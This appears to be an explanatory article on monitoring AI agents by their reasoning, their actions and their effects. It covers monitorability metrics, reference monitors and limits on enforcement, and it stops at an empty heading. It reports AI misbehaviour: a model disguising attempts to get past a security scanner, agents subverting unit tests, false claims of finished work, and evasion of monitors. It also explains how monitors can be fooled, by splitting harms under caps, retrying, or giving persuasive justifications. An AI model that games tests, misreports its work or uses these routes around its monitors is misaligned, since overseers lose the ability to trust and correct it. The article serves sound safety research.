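# Monitoring AI agents by their effects on the environment or by their actions and reasoning

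## What an overseer can watch: reasoning, actions and effects

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or adjusts machinery, checks the result, and acts again, sometimes for hours without a person following each step. Monitoring is one way an overseer keeps an agent from doing harm. A monitor can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, as long as it observes the agent and can raise an alarm or stop it.

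*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, defines monitoring as detecting potentially dangerous actions and responding to them. It treats monitoring as a late defence, meant to catch what training failed to remove, and in some deployments it is the last one. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, uses the word much more broadly and lists thirteen types of monitoring, including checks on fairness, on energy use and on AI research as a field. An overseer who has to decide whether to stop one particular agent has the narrower problem of choosing where in the agent's working cycle to look.

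### The agent loop

An agent built on a language model goes round the same loop until it finishes the task or someone stops it.

1. The agent observes the state of its environment, or as much of it as files, messages and instruments report.
2. It reasons. Many current models write out text before they act or answer, and this text is their chain of thought.
3. It proposes an action, usually a tool call: the name of a tool plus the details that the tool needs.
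4. The surrounding software carries out the action.
5. The state of the environment changes.
6. A sensor reports part of the change, and the report feeds the next observation. The sensor may be a thermometer, but a log file or a count of database records does the same work.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) formalizes the middle of this loop. Let *s* be the part of the environment's state that matters to the safety policy, and let *t* be a tool call. A transition function Δ gives the next state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), and a policy Π assigns every state either Allow or Block. When the agent issues *t*, the monitor suspends execution, computes *s′* and applies Π to it. If the result is Block, the tool doesn't run, the state stays at *s*, and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else. If the result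 is Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

This notation begins at the tool call, but a monitor can also look at what comes before and after it. After step 2, it can read the chain of thought that led to the call. Between steps 3 and 4, it can apply an action check, which tests a proposed action before the software carries it out. After step 6, it can do consequence monitoring, which measures the state of the environment to see what the agent's actions have changed. This actual state may differ from the one that Δ predicted.

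Before the agent acts, an overseer can monitor signals inside the model as well as its text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that reads these signals each time the agent might use a tool, and compares them with what the task requires and with what the software then does. Agents normally run without this kind of monitoring, so, according to the paper, a wrong or missing tool call becomes visible only after execution, through logs or checks on the output.

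### A server room

Suppose an agent runs the three chillers that cool a server room, with instructions to protect the servers and save electricity. The room is at 22 °C, and heat damages the equipment at 35 °C. One evening the agent decides to switch off two chillers, which would warm the room by 0.2 °C a minute.

The set-up resembles real systems. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe a system that directly controlled the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. A local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before implementing them. In *Dual-Loop Control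 in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method on a real data centre's cooling system and likewise report that readings and control actions are usually minutes apart. Unlike these systems, the invented one is a language-model agent, and a monitor can also read its written chain of thought.

In the server room, that text might read roughly, "The computing load is low tonight and one chiller can cope alone, so switching off the other two will save power." It shows a monitor both the agent's aim and the false belief behind the plan, that one chiller is enough. But nothing in the text marks the belief as false, so a monitor with no information about the cooling system may judge the plan sensible.

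An action check receives a command to switch off chiller 2, then one to switch off chiller 3. A rule that requires at least two running chillers would allow the first command and block the second. A rule that permits switching off any single chiller, applied to each command separately, would allow both. The commands would be the same whether the agent was following a maintenance schedule or trying to ruin the servers.

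In consequence monitoring, the overseer starts with the thermometer. One minute after the second chiller stops, the room is at 22.2 °C, a rise that could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. A sensor that reports every five minutes, like those in Google's system, would show 22, then 23, then 24 °C. Temperature here is a slow variable, a measurable feature of the environment that changes little with any one action and shows harm only as the changes add up. An open door or a sudden jump in computing load could produce the same readings, so the overseer would need further evidence, such as each chiller's on-off record, to establish that the agent was responsible.

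The comparison between monitors changes when the agent fails to act. Suppose the agent has a good reason to switch off both chillers for a few minutes but then fails to switch them back on. *Beyond the Black Box* includes missed tool calls among the cases a monitor should distinguish. An ordinary action check is poorly suited to catching this one because it runs when the agent proposes an action. The temperature still rises, so a monitor that tracks effects could detect the failure.

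### Intent, means and results

An agent's reasoning is evidence of what it is trying to do, its actions are evidence of how it tries to do it, and the effects are evidence of what resulted. An overseer would like to know all three, but evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work unattended for very long periods, that tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. After a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome. The model's reasoning, however, stated outright that it was taking these steps to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to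 consider what a whole sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is permissible. The incident makes a good case for reading a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show how often other models will be as open about their purpose.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that checks the agent's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but nothing the agent wrote to explain itself, because an agent can write a persuasive justification for a bad action and a classifier that reads it may accept it. When the developers included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on their test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still calls action checks and chain-of-thought monitoring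 complementary. An action check can stop a model that hides its intentions if the action itself breaks a rule, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a model that states a harmful purpose but takes actions that look harmless.

An agent can cause harm without intending to. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. For example, an agent may believe that a resource belongs to a test environment when other people are relying on it. A monitor that searches the agent's reasoning for hostile plans will find none, and a check on its actions will help only if it has better information than the agent about what the resource is. The server-room agent makes this kind of mistake about the chillers, and the rising temperature would expose it even if every monitor of its reasoning and actions relied on the same false assumption. Monitoring effects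 can reveal harm even when nobody foresaw how it would happen, provided that someone chose the right quantity to measure.

### Before the action or after it

A blocking monitor runs before an action and can prevent it, while a reviewing monitor runs afterwards and can still raise an alarm, start a repair or stop the agent's next action. Claude Code's classifier does both when the main agent delegates work to a subagent. It checks the assignment first and can refuse it. When the subagent returns its results, the classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions. If something looks wrong, the main agent receives the results with a warning.

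Whether a monitor watches reasoning, actions or effects, it can either block the agent or review its work afterwards. For example, it can read a chain of thought while the agent waits, or the next morning. Consequence monitoring always comes after at least one effect, but it can still block the next action. The monitor that OpenAI introduced after its incident follows a long session as it unfolds and can pause it. The user then looks at what happened and resumes the work if the alarm was false. The pause stops the remaining steps but doesn't undo the earlier ones. Yampolskiy makes a related distinction between live monitoring, which tracks a system in real time, and slow monitoring, which evaluates it at intervals over a longer period.

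Forecasts of effects belong with action checks, because they test a proposal and don't measure anything it has caused. The function Δ in the formal loop predicts a state before the tool runs, and Google's cooling system predicted temperatures for actions it had not yet taken. Zhang and colleagues go further and test whole control policies in a digital twin, a simulation that is kept in step with the real plant by sensor data. The distinction matters when the forecast is wrong. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a control engineering tutorial, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model no longer holds once the real system departs significantly from the model. In the server room, if the simulation overstated the power of a single chiller, the agent's plan would pass the check, but the thermometer would then read higher than forecast.

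### False alarms, missed cases and fallbacks

A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging or blocking something harmless, or it can miss something dangerous. Anthropic measured both kinds of error for its classifier. On 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases the percentage is rough, but Anthropic presents it as the honest number and advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier where the stakes are high. Human review is also fallible. When Claude Code asked users to approve commands one at a time, they accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic suspects they often weren't paying close attention. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the classifier had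 become the default by August 2026.

How many false alarms an overseer can tolerate depends on the response to an alarm. According to Shah and colleagues, shutting down the agent is so disruptive that the monitor would have to be almost always right when it raises an alarm. They expect that in practice even a high-confidence alarm should usually lead to a detailed audit before any shutdown, except in deployments where speed is critical. A milder response they discuss is to replace the suspicious action with a safer one, perhaps from a less capable but more trusted model.

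Stopping an agent also leaves open what should run in its place. A fallback is a simple, trusted controller or procedure that takes over when a monitor intervenes. The idea is old in control engineering. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces its formal statement to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller does the ordinary work and a verified baseline controller takes over when something threatens the safety conditions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. It did not need to identify the cause of the descent. Hobbs and colleagues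 say one of the main attractions of such systems is that the safety mechanism works the same way whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network is at the controls.

Doing nothing is often a safe fallback, but it can be dangerous. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where stopping the agent is not enough because something still has to steer. Similarly, if the monitor in the server room freezes the agent after both chillers have gone off, they stay off and the room keeps warming. A usable fallback would be a simple thermostat rule that turns all three chillers on. Gamble and Gao describe an arrangement of this kind at Google, where operators could switch the cooling from AI control to the site's own rules at any time.

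For each combination of monitor and fallback, an overseer needs to ask how late it is possible to act and what the agent is allowed to do until then. An alarm on the room's temperature leaves the agent free to run the chillers in any way, but goes off only after the room has begun to warm. A ban on switching off more than one chiller applies before any warming starts, but it also rules out switching off two for a few harmless minutes. Google's engineers faced the same difficulty when they confined their system to a narrower operating range for safety and gave up some of the possible energy savings.

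## Reading the agent's reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model, and it need not be especially capable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, notes that most early experiments gave written instructions to a model less capable than the agent it was watching.

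1. The agent works on its task, and software records the chain of thought, usually with the tool calls and their results.
2. The software puts this record, or a chosen part of it, into the monitor's prompt, with instructions on what to look for.
3. The monitor reads the record and returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no or a grade of severity.
4. A rule turns the verdict into a response. The software may block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the record for closer review.

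OpenAI tested a monitor that read an agent's reasoning, intermediate actions and final output on programming tasks. The agent received a partly written code repository and had to make it pass all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks on whether code works. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to get round the tests. Such attempts can be easy to spot because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

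The monitor's results depend heavily on the question in step 2. A monitor told to look for unchecked assumptions as well as sabotage might flag the server-room agent's remark that one chiller is enough.

OpenAI now monitors its models in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The first layer looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can go through the whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

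### Why hard tasks bring reasoning into the open

Korbak and colleagues base their case for this kind of monitoring on how language models compute. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce each token (a word or part of a word) by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but information can return to the earlier layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters the first layer on the next pass. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything. Any longer chain of steps must pass through the text, which serves as working memory, much as paper does for someone multiplying two large numbers.

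This shows that hard tasks force some information into the chain of thought, but not that anyone can read it. A model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because models trained on human writing tend to use language as people do. Their argument also assumes that the worst things an agent could do require long reasoning. They find this likely for plans that involve evading detection, such as sabotage, but leave open whether it holds for the most serious harms in general. An agent that already has authority over something important may need very little reasoning to do damage with it.

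On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit. A monitor can use this reasoning, but training or awareness of being watched might change the habit. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the early success of chain-of-thought monitoring came from models needing to reason in writing and how much came from habit.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning fragile for several reasons. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and if only the final answer counts, nothing in that training keeps the reasoning in readable English. If developers instead reward the reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write text that no longer reflects how it decides. Rewards for pleasant answers can have a similar effect, because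 the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. New architectures might let a model take many more steps internally, so that it no longer needs the text as working memory.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in the argument even for present architectures. They gave difficult problems, including medical diagnoses, to four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the target answer without a chain of thought. They compared answers with and without particular facts about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the models almost never mentioned either influence.

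Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need text for one part of a task and not for another. It might have to convert laboratory values step by step, but factor the patient's age into the diagnosis in a single pass through its layers. Likewise, the server-room agent might need pages of text to schedule the chillers, while a tendency to value cheap electricity over safe temperatures could influence the schedule without appearing in the text. They suspect that monitoring becomes reliable once the harmful part itself needs enough consecutive steps. If so, the argument would still hold for elaborate plots, but not for biases and small lapses.

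### How to measure monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can tell whether an agent's behaviour has a particular feature, such as being harmful. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that explains itself perfectly in French has low monitorability for a monitor that can't read French.

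Measuring it requires knowing the right answer independently of the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues use three types of evaluation to get that answer.

An intervention evaluation changes something in the prompt and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent. For example, researchers might add a line to a multiple-choice question hinting that a professor favours answer D. If the agent chooses D more often with the hint than without it, the hint affected its answers, and a good monitor should find signs of this.

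A process evaluation uses problems with only a few known routes to the solution. In one problem, the agent must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three valid routes, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly followed one of these routes, so the researchers check whether the monitor can find one in what the agent wrote.

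In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers ask the monitor about something they can establish from the result. For example, if all the tests pass on an impossible programming task, the agent must have subverted them. The monitor has to find evidence that the agent decided to do so.

In each type, Guan and colleagues vary what the monitor sees. A reasoning-only monitor sees only the chain of thought, an actions-only monitor sees only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and a third monitor sees everything.

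"Actions only" is a slightly misleading name, because tool responses such as test results and file listings contain some evidence of the agent's effects on the environment. But the monitor gets this evidence only for what the agent happened to check. In the server room, it would see the temperature only if the agent asked for a reading. The comparison therefore doesn't test reasoning against independent measurements of the environment.

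### The metric

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor with a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 0.99 each scores 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 but a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0.

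The more familiar F1 score would mislead here. It combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

Precision depends on how often the agent misbehaves in the first place. Take the same monitor, with both rates at 0.99, and apply it to three agents that misbehave at different rates:

| Share of runs with misbehaviour | Precision | F1 | Product of the two rates |
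|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The best-behaved agent looks the hardest to monitor when monitors are scored by F1, even though the monitor tells that agent's bad runs from its good ones as well as it does for other agents. A useless monitor can also get a high F1. If 90% of runs contain misbehaviour, a monitor that flags every run gets an F1 of about 0.95.

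The product is the right measure for comparing models, but an overseer who responds to the alarms also needs to know the base rate. In the last row of the table, 100,000 runs would produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose an agent picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share. This is lenient, because in their worked example the agent follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. The hint therefore caused 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. Process evaluations are also lenient,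 because the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. They do this because an agent with a wrong answer may still have used the right theorem, so there are no reliable negative cases.

### What the tests found

GPT-5 Thinking was a much better monitor when it read only the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions, their results and the final answer. It generally did best when it saw everything. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues conclude that monitorability is fairly high when the agent reasons at medium or greater length, and generally quite low when the monitor sees only actions or a short chain of thought.

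A developer can therefore deploy a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can be as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

Monitoring failed most clearly on tasks that the agent could not complete because its tools were broken or information was missing. To misbehave, the agent only had to claim that it had done the work, and a lie that simple probably needs no written reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' view that monitoring is least dependable where a model doesn't need to reason in writing. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

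### Useful without being complete

A chain of thought can leave out most of what a model computed and still be good evidence. To stop an agent from cheating on its tests, a monitor has to detect that the agent has decided to cheat, but not how the model parsed the code or why it considered one shortcut before another. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which is how accurately the text reflects the model's internal reasoning. Bürger and colleagues add that a text recording every influence would amount to a transcript of the whole computation, which nobody could use as an explanation.

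The omissions can still matter. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in an April 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may understate how much the text reveals, because later work by Zaman and Srivastava, which Exame also describes, shows that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. But text that doesn't mention the hint three times out of four is a poor guide for an overseer who wants to know whether the model used one, even if it reveals other things well.

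In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning text and whether it contains everything the person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly in 2025. Emmons and colleagues warn that such ratings cannot replace tests against a model trying to evade its monitor. A persuasive false explanation could presumably score well on both measures.

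### Reading internal activations

Some monitors examine a language model's activations instead of its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt, and anyone with access to the model's internals can examine them. The activation probes in OpenAI's first layer of monitoring work this way. A probe is typically a small classifier that developers train to recognise a particular pattern, so it detects only what they thought to look for.

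*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a more open-ended method called the Jacobian lens. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how each activation affects what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists, places these concepts in a band of the model's middle layers. The method is relevant to monitoring, regardless of the comparison with human consciousness, because a concept may be available inside the model but absent from its chain of thought.

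If the server-room agent wrote only about saving power while the lens picked up "overheating", a monitor would have a reason to look more closely. But this would not show what the agent intended, since an agent carefully avoiding overheating would also be using that concept. Bownds notes that most of the model's processing lies outside this set of concepts, so the lens also gives only a partial view. Using it also requires access that most users lack. Even the written reasoning is often unavailable, since some companies supply only summaries of it. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated security tasks.

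### The accidental grading of reasoning

OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the content of chains of thought during reinforcement learning, so that they stay informative. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for recent models, because the language models that graded the agent's work could read its reasoning. OpenAI discovered this by running a new automatic detector on past training runs. After investigating, it concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm.

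OpenAI showed a draft of the investigation to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out the two main pieces of evidence. First, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades. Second, scores on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the score.

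The reviewer mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had added about deploying the models. His remaining doubt was about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalized it only in those runs, the model could learn over a very large amount of training to omit such remarks without changing anything the monitorability tests measure. He put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but the developer would have lost early evidence of the model's motives.

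Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's reviewer warns against focusing only on such accidents. Rewards for good answers can also change the reasoning, and new models may inherit flaws when they train on the output of older ones.

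### The decline in 2026

GPT-6 Astra showed the broader decline that Korbak and colleagues had feared. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on an updated version of the tests by Guan and colleagues. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer texts. The monitor that saw everything also did worse at most lengths, while the actions-only monitor did better. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. But in a medical test where the prompt included the patient's own diagnosis, the problem persisted at longer lengths. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's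 answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of it. Part of the improvement in actions-only monitoring came from a task in which both models secretly passed on confidential figures. Astra scored as more monitorable on that task because it hid the figures less well.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Astra bear directly on the working-memory argument. The institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but if its figure is even roughly right, many tasks that once required a model to reason in writing no longer do.

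Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of such control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. In chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra could also sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to secretly solve mathematics problems that it could not do without writing, a monitor with access to everything always noticed. So the working-memory argument still seems to hold for hard enough tasks, but those tasks now have to be harder than before.

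The cause remains uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the greater control. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. It also reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report on monitorability.

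In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a more general explanation. Base models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compared 12 models, supports this caveat about proxies. It found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the evaluation used. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless reported that several of the properties that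 make systems monitorable are weakening.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company found evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

However, a monitor doesn't always do better when it sees both the actions and the reasoning. Exame describes a simulated security test by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop, so the result may not apply in other settings. It is the opposite of what Guan and colleagues usually found, but it resembles Anthropic's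 experience with Claude Code, whose classifier did worse when it could read the agent's own messages. An overseer could guard against this by having one monitor read only the actions and another read the reasoning, and responding if either raises an alarm. A persuasive explanation could then no longer outweigh the evidence of the actions, but the overseer would have to handle false alarms from both monitors.

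## Checking actions before they are carried out

An agent's explanation can't sway a monitor that checks only actions. This monitor doesn't have to be a language model and can be an ordinary program that tests every tool call against written rules. In computer security, such a program is called a reference monitor, an idea that Solko-Breslin and colleagues trace to a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. It sits between another program and the resources that program requests, and the monitor works only if every request has to pass through it. In their version for AI agents, an attacker may know all the rules and even control what the agent reads, but can't bypass the monitor, disable it or change its policy.

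### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an agent is preparing a document for an outside supplier. It redacts file A, combines the result with file B, copies the combined text into a third file and asks to send that file to the supplier.

In the agent loop's notation, the state *s* records which files contain sensitive data, and the tool call *t* is the request to send the third file. In the predicted next state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), the supplier has a copy of the file. The policy Π returns Block if that copy contains sensitive data and Allow if it doesn't.

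To know what the third file contains, the monitor must have updated *s* after every earlier call. It needs a rule for each kind of tool:

- A copy is sensitive if the original is.
- A combined file is sensitive if either of its sources is.
- A redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.

If A is sensitive but B is not, and the redaction worked, the third file contains nothing sensitive and the monitor allows the call. If B is also sensitive, the monitor blocks the call.

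In practice, such facts are rarely certain. In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' example, there is a 90% chance that A is sensitive, a 20% chance that B is, and a 10% chance that the redaction tool fails. If these events are independent, the probability that sensitive data from A survives redaction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the third file is sensitive is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

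But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, which contributes 0.1, and B is sensitive only on other occasions, which adds 0.2, for a total risk of 0.3. If the policy blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence would send the file, while one that allows for the worst case would block it. Assuming independence can cause much larger errors. It implies that running the same redaction tool twice cuts a 10% failure rate to 1%, but a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again.

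Solko-Breslin and colleagues developed a fast way to calculate an upper bound on this worst-case risk. On sequences of shell commands, with a risk limit of 20%, their monitor blocked every violation and nothing else, taking about a fifth of a second on average. A monitor that first rounded each probability to yes or no blocked only 72% of the violations. However, the researchers generated the probabilities at random and counted a sequence as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was over the limit. The test shows that the method calculates risk well, but not that it would stop real leaks.

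This kind of check judges predicted effects, so it is only as good as its model of the environment. The rule for copying a file is obvious, but some commands run other commands, and agents often write a new script and run it immediately, so nobody can write a rule for that script in advance. If Δ leaves out one of the script's effects, Π never tests that effect. On long tasks, if the monitor has no information about how the uncertain facts are related, its worst-case estimate can climb towards 100% as the agent combines more files, until it blocks harmless calls as well.

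### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor cannot enforce some policies even if it predicts every effect correctly. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it. As Basin et al. (2012) explain, these policies must be safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The violation therefore happens at a definite step, and a monitor that predicts it can halt the run just before. "Never send sensitive data to an outsider" is a safety property, because the violation happens when the data is sent.

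A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every valid invoice is eventually paid" by halting the agent, because a halted agent never pays. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a similar rule in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* and point out that an agent complies whether it pays at once or months later. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor can never determine that the agent has broken the rule.

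With a 30-day deadline, the violation would happen at a definite time, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it by blocking an action, because the agent would break the rule by failing to pay in time. The monitor would need a fallback that can pay the invoice. For the same reason, blocking actions couldn't have stopped the earlier agent from leaving its chillers off.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. For example, a rule might require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Some monitors in the security literature can delay an action and release it later, so they could hold the payment until the program issued the confirmation. A monitor that has to allow or block each call immediately can't do this. If it allows the payment, it can't retrieve the money when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the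 payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

Ray proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule without interfering with compliant agents only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory and accurate information to recognise a violation. For example, an assistant that handles email and payments might have to keep its total daily transfers to each recipient below a cap, send nothing after the user withdraws permission, and never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. A program can check the first two rules exactly. The third requires judging whether a text contains personal data. A classifier will sometimes get this wrong, so the monitor will have an error rate and can't guarantee that the rule is followed.

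The rules themselves can be hard to check. Ray shows that if a policy language has two counters that can go both up and down, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. With some further restrictions, counters that only go up avoid this problem, and they are enough for spending caps and quotas.

### When every step is acceptable

Suppose a company forbids transfers of more than $5,000 and the agent makes three payments of $3,100 to the same person. A check that looks at each payment separately allows all three, although together they come to $9,300. Ray's daily cap closes this gap with a counter for each recipient and day. Before the monitor allows a transfer of *v*, it tests whether

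amount already sent + *v* ≤ cap

With a cap of $5,000, the first payment passes and the second fails because it would bring the total to $6,200. The server-room rule requiring at least two running chillers works the same way.

Remembering past actions helps only if the overseer tracks the right total. An agent can get around a cap per recipient by paying three accomplices, or a daily cap by spreading payments over three days. The overseer can add more counters, but each one covers only a way of splitting the harm that someone has thought of. Where small changes build up in one place, as heat does, measuring the result may be easier than adding up the actions.

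An agent can also get past an imperfect monitor by trying often enough. If a monitor misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *H* violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a miss rate of 5% and ten attempts, that chance is about 40%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that finds a kind of violation the monitor misses can keep repeating it.

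### Language models and long records

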